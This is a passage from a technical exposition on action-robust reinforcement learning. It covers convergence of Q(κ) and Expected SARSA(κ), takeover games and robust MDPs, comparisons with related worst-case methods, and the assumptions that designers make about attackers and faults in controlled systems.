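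A designer who wants the agent to stop exploring eventually would reduce ε over time. Singh and colleagues call schedules that allow this "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. The agent must try every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting, but become greedy in the limit. One such schedule sets ε = c/n on the n-th visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. The chance of exploring goes to zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of exploratory moves grows without bound. Exploration is still slow in practice, since with c = 0.9, a million visits to a state include only about 13 exploratory moves, or about three for each of four actions.

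Klima and colleagues left it open whether Expected SARSA(κ) converges under such a schedule with κ fixed, and conjectured that it might. No published proof seems to have followed, but the lemma they had already used is enough for one. They applied it to the distance from the ordinary optimal values, which is why κ had to vanish. If we measure the distance from the robust values of Q(κ) instead, κ can stay where it is. The target of Expected SARSA(κ) then differs from that of Q(κ) only by

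γ (1 − κ) ε [max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)]

and this goes to zero with ε, since the Q-values stay within bounds. The other conditions of the lemma hold as before. Expected SARSA(κ) with fading exploration therefore converges to the same robust values as Q(κ), and the conjecture is true for tables with a discount below 1.

### Without a discount

Klima and colleagues set γ to 1 in all their experiments, so neither theorem applies. With γ at 1, a sweep never enlarges the difference between two tables, but it may not shrink it either. The sum of future rewards may even be infinite, depending on what an attacker can do to keep the agent from finishing.

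Take a corridor of two squares with the goal at one end and a wall at the other. Every move costs 1. The agent steps towards the goal, and an attacker, in control with probability κ at each step, pushes it back. From the far square, a push only bumps the agent into the wall. The values are then

V(near) = −1 + κ V(far)

V(far) = −1 + (1 − κ) V(near) + κ V(far)

and the solution is V(near) = −1/(1 − κ)² and V(far) = V(near) − 1/(1 − κ).

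| κ | Value of near square | Value of far square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −1.23 | −2.35 |
| 0.5 | −4 | −6 |
| 0.9 | −100 | −110 |

The values get worse quickly, but they are finite for every κ below 1 because the agent eventually controls two steps in a row and escapes. The robust values are also finite in cliff walking, where a fall only sends the agent back to the start and the goal is never more than 14 moves away. With κ = 0.1, the agent has a 23% chance of staying in control for 14 steps in a row, so an agent that always heads straight for the goal needs at most about 61 steps on average, even against the worst attacker. The penalty for each step is at most 100, so the expected total penalty is finite.

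If a pit with no way out replaces the wall in the corridor, and every further step there gives a reward of −1, two pushes in a row trap the agent for good. Without discounting, both squares are then worth minus infinity, even if κ is one in a million. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pit would be worth only −10. If waiting in the pit instead gives a reward of 0, again without discounting, the equation for the pit's value sets that value equal to itself. Any number satisfies this equation, so the learner never corrects the value it started with.

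*Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (Yu, 2014) gives two conditions under which Q-learning converges in games between two players with opposite interests. The games have a finite number of states, no discounting, and a final state that adds no loss. First, each player must have some fixed policy that prevents an infinite loss whatever the other does. Second, if a pair of policies, one for each player, might never reach the final state, it must lead to an infinite loss for one of the players from at least one starting state. Under these conditions, the equation for the values has exactly one solution, and Q-learning converges to it.

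Cliff walking meets these conditions for any κ below 1 when the agent and attacker are treated as the two players. The agent can protect itself by heading for the goal, no move hurts the attacker because every move gives the agent a negative reward, and an endless walk gives the agent an infinitely negative total reward. The robust values are therefore finite and unique. However, Yu's algorithm is for two-player games and differs from Q(κ), which uses a single table.

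An older result that Yu describes fills this gap for a deterministic grid. It guarantees convergence if the equation has one solution, the estimates stay within bounds, and a sweep is a non-expansion in which raising one entry never lowers another. Sweeps under Q(κ) have this last property, since raising a Q-value can't reduce a maximum or a minimum. If the table starts at zero, which is higher than every robust value, updates keep each estimate between its robust value and zero, so Q(κ) converges on the undiscounted cliff.

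A controller in a power network has no goal square to reach and may run for years, so its undiscounted losses could add up without limit. Its designer would need a discount factor, which would have to be close to 1 for losses far in the future to count. The theorems then hold, but each sweep guarantees only a little progress. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 sweeps to guarantee that the difference between two tables shrinks to a hundredth of its original size, compared with 44 sweeps when γ = 0.9.

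## What decision problem do the learned values solve?

Klima and colleagues call the values that Q(κ) learns with a fixed κ optimal, meaning only that these values solve the method's own equation. A designer also needs to know for which decision problem the learned policy is optimal. This depends on what else might take control. With a fault that always behaves in the same way, the agent solves an ordinary MDP with altered rewards and transitions. With an attacker, it solves a two-player game.

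### A fault as part of the environment

Suppose that a faulty controller π₀ takes over with probability ρ and never changes how it acts. The agent cannot influence it, so the fault might as well belong to the environment. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, make this precise with a surrogate MDP. It has the same states, actions and discount factor as the ordinary problem, but its rewards and transition probabilities already include the fault:

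R_ρ(s, a) = (1 − ρ) R(s, a) + ρ Σ π₀(b | s) R(s, b)

P_ρ(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ρ) P(s′ | s, a) + ρ Σ π₀(b | s) P(s′ | s, b)

The agent selects a, and the sums run over the actions b that the fault might substitute. Shani et al. prove that a policy's value in the surrogate equals its value in the ordinary problem where, with probability ρ, the fault overrides the agent's action. The best policy in the surrogate is therefore the best policy for an agent subject to the fault. Because the surrogate is an ordinary MDP, at least one best policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state.

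In the paper, the fixed controller is the agent's own random exploration, with ρ equal to ε. A SARSA agent in the cliff-walking task seeks the best policy for this surrogate problem, so it keeps away from the edge.

The surrogate's Q-values are not quite the ones that a learner with the mixture target stores. In the surrogate, a is the action the agent selects, and the fault may replace it at once. The mixture target's Q(s, a) assumes that a takes effect. One table follows from the other:

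surrogate value of a = (1 − ρ) Q(s, a) + ρ Σ π₀(b | s) Q(s, b)

The last term is the same for every a, so the actions are in the same order in both tables as long as ρ is below 1. For example, with Q-values of 10, 6 and −50 and a random fault on 10% of steps, the surrogate values are 7.87, 4.27 and −46.13.

Shani and colleagues also prove that the agent never does worse than planned if the fault is rarer than the designer assumed, even though the policy is optimal for the higher rate and may be a poor choice for the lower one. The result fails for normally distributed noise on a continuous action, such as a motor's torque, where a policy that is optimal for strong noise can do worse when the noise weakens.

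### An attacker turns the problem into a game

No single surrogate can represent an attacker, because the most harmful action in a state depends on what the agent would do afterwards. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define a game for this case, the probabilistic action-robust MDP. The agent has a policy π and the adversary a policy π̄. At each step the adversary's choice takes effect with probability κ and the agent's with probability 1 − κ, so the machine follows the mixture (1 − κ)π + κπ̄. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return against the adversary that harms it most:

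max over π, min over π̄, of the expected value of r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

To see that Q(κ) solves this game, take a single state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if action a takes effect now and both sides play as well as they can from then on. If the agent picks its action with probabilities μ(a) and the adversary with probabilities ν(b), the state is worth

(1 − κ) Σ μ(a) Q(s, a) + κ Σ ν(b) Q(s, b)

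The agent controls only the first sum, so it does best by putting all its weight on the highest Q-value. The adversary controls only the second sum and does best by putting all its weight on the lowest. These choices give the Q(κ) formula for V(s), so the values of the game solve the same equation as the robust values. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the table that Q(κ) converges to contains the values of the game.

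The split into two sums also means that some best policy is deterministic, because an average can't exceed its largest entry and the agent therefore gains nothing by choosing at random. Neither side's best choice depends on the other's, so it doesn't matter who commits first, and the highest return the agent can guarantee (max-min) equals the lowest return the adversary can hold it to (min-max). Tessler and colleagues prove both properties for the game as a whole. In games with simultaneous moves, the agent may need to randomise to do its best, and max-min and min-max often differ if the players may not randomise.

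Klima and colleagues assume that the attacker observes the agent's strategy before moving. This assumption looks milder given that max-min equals min-max, because an attacker that had to commit first could do just as much damage, provided it knew the environment well enough to find its best policy.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, prove the same two properties for episodes with a fixed number of steps and no discount. They work backwards from the last step, where there is no future to value, so the sums stay finite. This requires a separate Q-table for each step, because a state can be worth less when little time remains. They also give an equation for the worst-case value of any policy π, which matches the formula for Expected SARSA(κ). If π stays fixed, Expected SARSA(κ) therefore learns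 how well π does against its worst-case attacker. If the agent is ε-greedy, the method solves a game in which the agent must cope with both an attacker and its own random actions.

The adversary in this game can also copy the agent's action some of the time, which amounts to taking over less often. The robust value is therefore a lower bound on the expected return of the best robust policy, provided that at each step, whatever happened earlier, another controller takes over with probability at most κ. The bound holds for random faults and attackers who choose poorly, as well as for the worst attacker.

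### When the attacker only disturbs the action

Tessler and colleagues define a second game, the noisy action-robust MDP, in which the adversary never takes over completely but interferes at every step. If the agent chooses a and the adversary b, the machine carries out

(1 − w) a + w b

where w is the strength of the disturbance. This makes sense only if actions are quantities that can be averaged, such as forces. Tessler and colleagues compare a takeover to somebody suddenly pushing a robot, and the noisy version to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

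The noisy game may require a random policy. Their example has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the action carried out. With w = 0.1, an agent that always chooses 1 meets an adversary that chooses −1. The machine carries out 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, for a reward of 0.64. Always choosing −1 is no better. But suppose that the agent tosses a coin between 1 and −1, and the adversary has to choose b without seeing the result. The expected reward is then

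½ (0.9 + 0.1b)² + ½ (−0.9 + 0.1b)² = 0.81 + 0.01b²

The adversary can do no better than b = 0, so the agent gets 0.81. The coin helps the agent because the reward depends on both choices together, and an adversary who knows the sign of the agent's action can push against it. In the takeover game with the same rewards and κ = 0.1, the agent chooses 1, the adversary chooses 0, and the expected reward is 0.9. Knowing the agent's choice would not help the adversary in this game, because only one of the two actions takes effect.

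Q(κ) therefore doesn't solve the noisy game. Other work continues to address that kind of attack. For example, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) studies an adversary that adds a disturbance of limited size to each action.

### The game as a set of possible models

In a robust MDP, the designer doesn't know the exact model of the environment but can specify a set of models, the uncertainty set, that should contain it. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst model in the set. Tessler and colleagues show that their takeover game is a robust MDP. Each adversary policy π̄ produces its own surrogate, and together the surrogates form the set:

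transitions (1 − κ) P + κ P^π̄, rewards (1 − κ) R + κ R^π̄, for every policy π̄

Here P^π̄ and R^π̄ are the transition probabilities and average rewards when the adversary chooses the action.

The same π̄ has to appear in both expressions. Tessler and colleagues write the transitions and rewards as two separate sets and take the worst member of each, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose one action gives a reward of −10 and leads to a state worth 0, while another gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth −10. Without discounting, an attacker who takes either action reduces the agent's return to −10. Choosing the worst reward and the worst transition separately would give a return of −20, which neither action can produce.

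Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that solving a robust MDP with an arbitrary uncertainty set is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case, and that the best policy may have to remember the past. The usual remedy is to require a rectangular set, in which the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. The takeover set is rectangular because an attacker who moves left in one state may still move right in the next. For rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst model for a given agent policy is an ordinary MDP in which the adversary makes the decisions and the rewards have their signs reversed. An attacker facing a fixed policy therefore gains nothing from remembering earlier steps.

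The takeover set is easy to specify, because one number defines it. But it's also narrow. Every model in it only redistributes consequences that the actions in a state already have. From the second row above the cliff, no single move reaches the cliff, so no model in the set contains a gust of wind that carries the agent over the edge from there. Raising κ doesn't help, since even at κ = 1 the attacker can only make one of the agent's own moves. The set also leaves out

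- a cliff edge that crumbles, or any other change in what an action does
- false sensor readings
- errors in the rewards or transitions the agent has learned.

If all actions in a state have the same consequences, the set contains only one model of that state, so the agent assumes nothing can go wrong there. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle every worst-case disturbance.

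### A bridge, a ferry and four kinds of worst case

Other methods also prepare an agent for the worst case, but the worst case differs between them. Three are similar enough to Q(κ) to be confused with it: minimax-Q, Heger's Q̂-learning, and the contamination model from Wang and Zou's (2021) *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*.

In one example, an agent at a fork can take a bridge or a ferry. Neither choice earns an immediate reward, and there is no discounting. On the bridge, the agent can keep walking, which is worth 10, or step off, which is worth −30. The ferry reaches a calm harbour with probability 0.8 and a rough one with probability 0.2. Both actions are worth 8 in the calm harbour and 3 in the rough one. Each method starts from these Q-values, and takeover, fault and contamination each have probability 0.1.

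| Method | What can go wrong | Bridge | Ferry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Only average bad luck | 10 | 7 | Bridge |
| Mixture target, random fault | A random action | 8 | 7 | Bridge |
| Q(κ) | The worst action | 6 | 7 | Ferry |
| Heger's Q̂-learning | The worst possible outcome | 10 | 3 | Bridge |
| Contamination | A jump to the worst state | 9.3 | 6.6 | Bridge |
| Minimax-Q, with gusts on the bridge | An opponent's own move | −10 | 7 | Ferry |

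Q(κ) prefers the ferry because nobody can do any harm there by seizing the controls. Heger's criterion protects against bad luck instead:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ min over possible s′ of [max Q(s′, a′)]

The minimum runs over every next state with positive probability, however small, so the ferry is worth only 3. But the bridge is worth the full 10, because the agent will certainly reach it and Heger's agent never steps off. Heger's criterion has a reputation for excessive pessimism, yet it ignores the one danger that κ describes. If the outcomes of actions aren't random, as on the ordinary cliff grid, it gives the same values as Q-learning.

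A recent result connects this criterion to modern robust MDPs. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) study sets of all models within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of a reference model. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the reference model. Once the allowed divergence reaches log(1/p), the worst case can put all the probability on any single state the action might lead to, and the equation becomes Heger's. With p = 0.2, this happens at a divergence of about 1.6. Wang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for each state-action pair is then roughly proportional to 1/p, which makes sense because the learner has to see the rarest outcome at least once.

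In the contamination model, the true transition probabilities are (1 − κ)p + κq, where p is the reference model for the chosen action and q can be any distribution over all the states. Wang and Zou write their method for costs, which an agent minimises. For rewards, the target is

r + γ [(1 − κ) max Q(s′, a′) + κ min over all states x of (max Q(x, a′))]

The formula resembles that of Q(κ), but here the disturbance moves the agent to the worst state anywhere and then leaves it in control. This includes the gust of wind that the takeover set leaves out. But the last term of the formula is the same whatever the agent does, so in a task that never ends, the agent's best policy is that of the ordinary problem with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − κ).

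Contamination doesn't make the agent cautious on the cliff either. The agent loses 100 for the move over the edge, but the model disturbs only the state where the agent ends up. The worst state in the model is the top left corner, 14 moves from the goal. An agent that learns with this target would still take the shortest route, along the edge.

In minimax-Q, where b is the opponent's own move, the value of a state is

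V(s) = max over μ, min over b, of Σ μ(a) Q(s, a, b)

The Q-values on the bridge are not enough to apply this, because they don't account for an opponent's moves. Suppose an opponent can send a gust from the left or the right while the agent leans left or right. The agent gets 10 if it leans into the gust and −30 otherwise. If the agent always leans the same way, the opponent can hold it to −30. If the agent tosses a coin to choose, it gets −10 on average.

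The takeover game is a special case of this, with Q(s, a, b) = (1 − κ) Q(s, a) + κ Q(s, b). Minimax-Q could solve it, but with four actions it would store 16 numbers for each state, while Q(κ) stores four.

### Recent work on robust MDPs

The takeover game is one of the easier robust MDPs to solve when the designer knows the model. It is a turn-based game in which chance decides who moves at each step. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) covers a class of robust MDPs that includes all such games. It proves that for a fixed discount factor, an algorithm that repeatedly evaluates a policy against its worst model and then improves it needs a number of arithmetic operations that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. That number doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have.

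For a learner that doesn't know the model, Sester and Decker (2026), in *Q-Learning Under Finite Model Uncertainty*, let the designer list several candidate models for each pair of state and action. Their version of Q-learning uses whichever candidate currently looks worst, and they prove that it converges to the best worst-case values. If rewards depend only on the state that the agent reaches, this can describe an attacker. For each action b that the attacker might take, the list would contain the candidate

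(1 − κ) P(s′ | s, a) + κ P(s′ | s, b)

The learner needs a simulator for every candidate model, whereas Q(κ) takes the attacker's options from its own table. But the learner's designer can add models with effects that no action would produce, such as the two-square gust.

Another refinement breaks ties between robust values. At κ = 0.075 the bridge and the ferry are both worth 7 under Q(κ), but if no attack comes, the bridge is worth 10 and the ferry still 7. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes that, among policies that do equally well in the worst case, the agent should choose one that also does as well as possible under less hostile conditions. Here that means taking the bridge. The paper proves that such a policy always exists when the uncertainty set is rectangular, and that finding one takes only slightly more computation than solving the robust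 MDP.

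## What must be assumed about attackers and faults?

Q(κ) prepares an agent as well as possible for one particular kind of opponent. The designer has to assume five things:

- the list of controllers is complete
- an attacker knows the agent's Q-values and moves with that knowledge
- the attacker wants exactly the opposite of what the agent wants
- it can use only the agent's own actions
- takeovers are independent from one step to the next.

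A real intruder is unlikely to fit all five. Some of the errors only make the agent too cautious, while others leave it exposed.

### A complete list of controllers

If the list is complete, the agent can prepare for every controller without encountering any of them. Klima and colleagues require only that the list and its probabilities be approximately right, and they argue that experts in many fields know which attacks and faults to expect. But the agent can choose badly if the list omits a controller. In the bridge and ferry example, if the designer lists only a random fault that controls 10% of steps, the agent values the bridge at 8 and takes it. If an attacker controls those steps instead, the bridge is worth only 6, and the agent should have taken the ferry, which is worth 7.

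A worst-case attacker on the list can stand in for controllers that the designer forgot. The robust value is still a lower bound on the expected return if the attacker's assumed share of control is at least as large as the forgotten controllers' combined share. But the agent then prepares for a deliberate attack even where the real problem is an accidental fault.

A designer could also revise the list during operation. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, study agents that start with a set of possible behaviours for the others around them and plan against those that best fit the actions seen so far. During the interaction, the agents use a statistical test to check whether the hypothesised behaviours are correct. A designer could use such a test to detect that an intruder's behaviour isn't on the list, but the test needs observations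 of the intruder's actions, which are scarce because takeovers are rare.

The agent in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) has several policies and shifts weight among them as conditions change. It collected more reward than two other methods in tests on a simulated walking robot, where attacks switched on and off at random or at regular intervals of 100 to 1,000 rounds. An agent can adapt over a hundred rounds, but it has no time to adapt if an attack blacks out a city in the first round.

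### What the attacker knows

An attacker cannot work out an agent's Q-values just by observing all its past actions, although Klima and colleagues justify the Stackelberg assumption by reasoning that it can. The attacker can infer from past actions which action the agent prefers, but many different Q-tables lead to the same preferences. Somebody who has watched an agent walk along the top row a thousand times still doesn't know whether the penalty for a fall is 100 or 20. To find the worst action, an attacker also has to understand the environment and the agent's rewards. The assumption is easier to accept in the patrol-planning games it comes from, which have helped to schedule airport security and US Coast Guard patrols, because an attacker there learns a lot just by seeing where the guards go.

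An attacker who knows less than the designer assumed does less harm, so overestimating its knowledge only makes the agent somewhat more cautious than necessary. The designer can also model partial knowledge directly. Suppose an attacker takes over on 10% of steps, finds the worst action half the time and otherwise picks at random. This is equivalent to listing a fully informed attacker with probability 0.05 and a random fault with probability 0.05. For the state with Q-values of 10, 6 and −50, the value is 5.93, compared with 4.00 for an attacker who always finds the worst action.

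An attacker who knows more than the agent is a greater problem. An intruder with the wiring diagrams may know that a particular switch setting destroys a transformer, but if the agent has never tried that setting, the mixture target can fail to account for an attack that uses it.

The order of moves makes no difference for a single agent, but it can matter with two cooperating agents. The 2019 paper is inconsistent about the order in the two-agent case. It describes an attacker who moves last, but its formula takes the minimum over the attacked agent's actions of the maximum over the other agent's actions, which lets the healthy agent respond to the attack.

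### An attacker with another aim

An electricity thief wants electricity, and any harm to the agent is a side effect. Suppose the three actions worth 10, 6 and −50 to the agent would bring the thief 0, 5 and 1. The thief takes the second action. With κ = 0.1, the state is worth 9.6 to the agent, but its Q(κ) value is 4.00 because Q(κ) is designed for a saboteur. An agent trained this way would take a long detour to avoid a state where the thief does almost no damage.

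In both of their 2018 papers, Klima and colleagues allow for other aims by giving each controller σ a Q-function of its own, Q_σ. All these functions learn from the same experience, which the agent generates with its behaviour policy π. The agent's own update stays as it was. The update for another controller is

Q_σ(s, a) ← Q_σ(s, a) + α w [r + γ V(s′) − Q_σ(s, a)], with w = σ(a | s) / π(a | s)

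The factor w is an importance weight, a standard tool for estimating what would happen under one policy from data collected under another. It gives more influence to actions that σ takes more often than π does, and less to those it takes less often. V(s′) is again an average over controllers, but each controller's value now comes from its own Q-function.

Neither paper tests this extension, and the formula needs some repairs. The reward r is the agent's own. Since both updates use the same r and the same V(s′), Q_σ moves towards the same numbers as the agent's table, only at a different speed, and the thief's aim never enters. The thief needs a separate reward, for example the energy diverted at each step. It also makes no sense for the agent's target to average the thief's values with the agent's, because stolen kilowatt-hours don't measure the agent's return. The thief's table should instead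 serve to predict the thief's action b, the one with the highest Q_σ, and the agent's table then supplies the value of b to the agent:

V(s′) = (1 − κ) max Q(s′, a) + κ Q(s′, b)

The designer now has to guess what the thief wants, and if the guess is wrong, the agent's value may be too high. Convergence is also less certain. When two actions are nearly tied in the thief's table, a tiny change there can switch b from an action worth 6 to one worth −50 for the agent. The agent's value then changes by much more than the table did, so the non-expansion argument doesn't apply.

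The importance weights become unstable when the agent rarely takes the attacker's actions. Suppose the agent has four actions and explores with ε = 0.1, and the thief always takes an action that the agent considers bad. The agent tries that action on 2.5% of its visits to the state, and then w = 1/0.025 = 40. On all other visits w is zero and Q_σ doesn't change. The weight is 1 on average, but its variance is 39. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 40 moves the estimate by four times its distance from the target. If the target stays at −10 and the estimate starts at 0, the next three times the agent tries the action, the estimate becomes −40, 80 and −280. As ε approaches zero, the weight grows without limit. If the thief's current policy never takes some action, the weight for that action is always zero, so the learner can't find out whether the thief would gain more from it.

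One-step updates can leave the weight out, because Q_σ(s, a) is the value of taking action a, no matter who took it. The general formula in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) also gives the first step a weight of 1. Weights are necessary only when an update adds up rewards from several steps, because π chose the actions in between. The weights for those steps multiply, so three steps like the one above give a weight of 64,000 once in 64,000 tries and zero otherwise.

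Munos and colleagues prevent this explosion with Retrace, which caps each ratio at 1. They prove that its expected updates lead to the correct values of a fixed policy, whatever policy collected the data. But if the agent and the attacker rarely choose the same actions, most of the products are close to zero, and Retrace learns little more than it would from one step. Klima and colleagues suggest Retrace as an extension in all three papers, mainly to speed up learning.

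### Actions the agent doesn't have

The assumption that an attacker has only the agent's actions is reasonable for an intruder who sends commands through the agent's own channel, but less so for one who reprograms the controller. For example, if the agent's software allows only one switching operation a minute, the agent has no action that matches the rapid switching by Zonouz's malware. Safety measures can cause the same problem. Langlois and Everitt mention that robot developers have restricted actions during training to prevent damage. The table then has no learned values for the actions that an attacker would most like to use.

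A designer can give the attacker a larger set of actions, B, which contains everything the machine can physically do:

V(s) = (1 − κ) max over a in A of Q(s, a) + κ min over b in B of Q(s, b)

The minimum over a larger set is still a non-expansion, so the convergence proof still holds. The agent never uses the extra actions in operation, but someone has to try them in a simulator to fill in their table entries.

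Even the larger set covers only attacks that work through commands. A designer worried about uncertain dynamics, disturbed rewards or noisy communication between agents needs a different method, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* points to separate lines of research on these problems.

### Attacks that last

A loose contact may well take over independently at each step, but an intruder usually keeps control for a while.

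Suppose that two bad steps in a row destroy a machine, a single one does no harm, and an attacker controls 2% of all steps. If the takeovers are independent, the chance that two in a row begin at any given step is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or about once in 2,500 steps. If they come in runs of ten, a run starts about once in 500 steps, and every run destroys the machine. The attacker then destroys the machine about five times as often while controlling the same share of steps.

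Bunching takeovers together can also reduce the danger. If a single bad step is enough to destroy the machine, independent takeovers destroy it about once every 50 steps, while takeovers in runs of ten destroy it only about once every 500.

A higher κ doesn't solve the problem. Setting κ to 0.045 would give the right rate for two bad steps in a row, since 0.045² is about 0.002, but it would overstate the danger from single steps more than twentyfold. The lower bound from the game also fails, because in the middle of a run the chance of a takeover is far above 2%.

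The direct repair is to track the controller in the state. Klima and colleagues rejected this partly because the attacker's rows would stay empty in training. But if the designer supplies the probability p that an attack starts and the probability q that it continues, the learner can fill both sets of rows from ordinary experience. Let Q₁(s, a) be the value of action a when the agent is in control, and Q₂(s, a) its value when the attacker is. After a recorded step from s to s′, the two targets are

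for Q₁: r + γ [(1 − p) max Q₁(s′, a′) + p min Q₂(s′, a′)]

for Q₂: r + γ [(1 − q) max Q₁(s′, a′) + q min Q₂(s′, a′)]

Each step updates both tables, because r and s′ depend only on the state and the action. If p and q are equal, both tables converge to the values of Q(κ). With q = 0.9, attacks last ten steps on average, so with p = 0.002 the attacker controls about 2% of all steps. The chance that an attack starts and lasts at least two steps is 0.0018, slightly less than in the example because one in ten attacks ends after a single step.

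The agent doesn't have to detect the attack. It can always follow Q₁, since its choice has no effect while the attacker is in control. This approach requires a second table and estimates of two probabilities instead of one. Both targets are still fixed-weight averages of maxima and minima, so the convergence proof for a discount below 1 also applies to them.

Modelling attacks that start and stop under particular conditions requires something closer to the "malicious options" of Klima and colleagues. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three parts: a policy, an initiation set of states where it can start, and a termination condition β(s), the probability that it stops on reaching state s. For an attack, the initiation set might contain the states in which a maintenance port is open. If engineers can reset the controller in some states, β would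 be 1 there. An agent that learns with such a model can avoid states where the port is open and stay near states where an attack would end quickly.

Sutton and colleagues note that an option of this kind cannot time out, because β depends only on the current state. To describe an attack that lasts exactly ten steps, the designer must add a step counter, which requires ten copies of the attacker's table.

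Some experimental evidence suggests that persistence matters. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) let an adversary disturb the actions of simulated robots by a limited amount at each step. In a second version, the disturbance could change by only about a fifth of that amount from one step to the next, so it tended to keep pushing in the same direction. Their method, GRAD, trains the agent and the adversary against growing collections of each other's policies. On a simulated humanoid, it beat earlier methods, including the two from Tessler and colleagues, by 17% under ordinary attacks and by 40% under persistent ones.

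This doesn't prove that persistent disturbances are worse in principle, because a perfect adversary without the extra restriction could make the same moves and would do at least as much harm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the restriction helps a learning adversary by giving it fewer attacks to search through. The evidence about Q(κ) is also indirect, because their adversaries blended a disturbance with the agent's action instead of replacing the action. *TCRL* (2026) deals with persistent attacks that falsify what the agent observes, with effects that grow over time. Its defence penalises correlation between rewards at different times.

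### An attacker who chooses the moment

In all these models, attacks begin at random. A patient attacker would instead wait until the agent is at the cliff edge. Klima and colleagues mention an attacker who decides when to strike, but only as future work.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, limit the number of deviations from normal instead of their probability. They argue that if deviations are rare and independent, there will be few in total, so it is enough to prepare for a small number in the worst places. Grand-Clément describes how to solve a version in which the adversary sees each of the agent's actions before deciding whether to deviate, and can deviate at most k times. The solution adds the number of deviations so far to the state, which makes k + 1 copies of each state.

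Suppose the attacker on the cliff grid can take over only once but can choose when. It can push the agent into the cliff on the first move, and the agent can't prevent that. If the attacker waits, the agent should walk one row above the edge, a 15-move route on which a single push can't send it over the cliff. After the attack, the agent should take the 13-move route along the edge, because the attacker can't take over again. An agent trained with Q(κ) can't switch routes, because its table has no record of past attacks.

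To make the switch, the agent must know that the attack has happened. Grand-Clément calls this an important limitation, because an agent that sees only states often can't tell a deviation from bad luck. Replaced actions are easier to detect, since the agent can compare its command with the action the machine carried out. But malware like Zonouz's, which sends false readings, could hide the difference.

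### Places where takeovers are likely

When p(σ | s) makes takeovers more likely in some states than in others, the agent can reduce the deduction for a possible attack by going to states where a bad action does little harm or where takeovers are unlikely. With a constant κ, it learns only to seek states where a bad action does little harm.

Suppose two routes lead through states whose best actions are worth 10 and 9, and the worst action in each state is worth 40 less than the best. If the takeover probability κ is the same in both states, the agent prefers the first route. But if the first route depends on an open radio link with a takeover probability of 5%, and the second on a cable with a probability of 1%, the states are worth 10 − 2 = 8 and 9 − 0.4 = 8.6, and the agent takes the second.

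Langlois and Everitt tested a similar choice in a small grid world with a bottle of whisky on the agent's path. Moving over the bottle earns a small reward, but from then on random actions often replace the agent's own, which makes the goal harder to reach. Q-learning learned to drink the whisky. A version of SARSA that learned from the actions actually carried out avoided it, but only after experiencing the random actions. With a mixture target, the designer could specify the takeover probabilities for a sober and a drunk agent in advance, if the state records whether the agent has drunk. Avoiding states where another controller is likely to take over may be unwanted when that controller is a legitimate human operator.

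State-dependent probabilities suit faults better than attackers. A worn actuator fails at the same rate whichever route the agent chooses, but an intruder who sees that the agent has abandoned the radio link may start attacking the cable, which would make the designer's 1% figure out of date.

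## What does protection cost when no attack comes, and how should κ be set?

An agent that learns with κ above zero prepares for takeovers that may never happen. If none do, any detour it makes for safety is wasted, and a longer detour wastes more. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on how often takeovers actually occur, which the designer usually knows only roughly.

### Two routes to a goal

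Suppose an agent at a fork can reach its goal along an edge or by a detour. Each move gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted. The edge route takes two steps and passes through one square beside a drop, where a wrong action gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. The detour takes three steps and passes through two squares, where a wrong action leaves the agent in place and wastes one step.

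On the edge square, an attacker is in control with probability κ and turns a cost of 1 into a cost of 100, so the route is worth

edge = −1 − (1 − κ) − 100κ = −2 − 99κ

On the detour, the agent needs 1/(1 − κ) attempts on average to get past each of the two squares:

detour = −1 − 2/(1 − κ)

These are the Q-values of the two actions at the fork.

| κ | Edge | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
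| 0 | −2 | −3 | Edge |
| 0.005 | −2.50 | −3.01 | Edge |
| 0.0103 | −3.02 | −3.02 | Equal |
| 0.1 | −11.9 | −3.22 | Detour |
| 0.5 | −51.5 | −5 | Detour |
| 0.99 | −100.01 | −201 | Edge |

The agent switches to the detour at κ ≈ 0.0103, or about one takeover per hundred steps. If no attack comes, the agent walks one more step than it needed to. Raising κ further doesn't lengthen the detour, so an agent that learned with κ = 0.5 walks the same three steps as one that learned with 0.02. Oddly, the agent returns to the dangerous route when κ is very high, as the last row of the table shows.

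### A limit on the price

In any finite problem with a discount factor below 1, the robust policy can lose only a limited amount when no attack comes. Let G again be the largest gap in any state between the ordinary optimal values of the best and worst actions.

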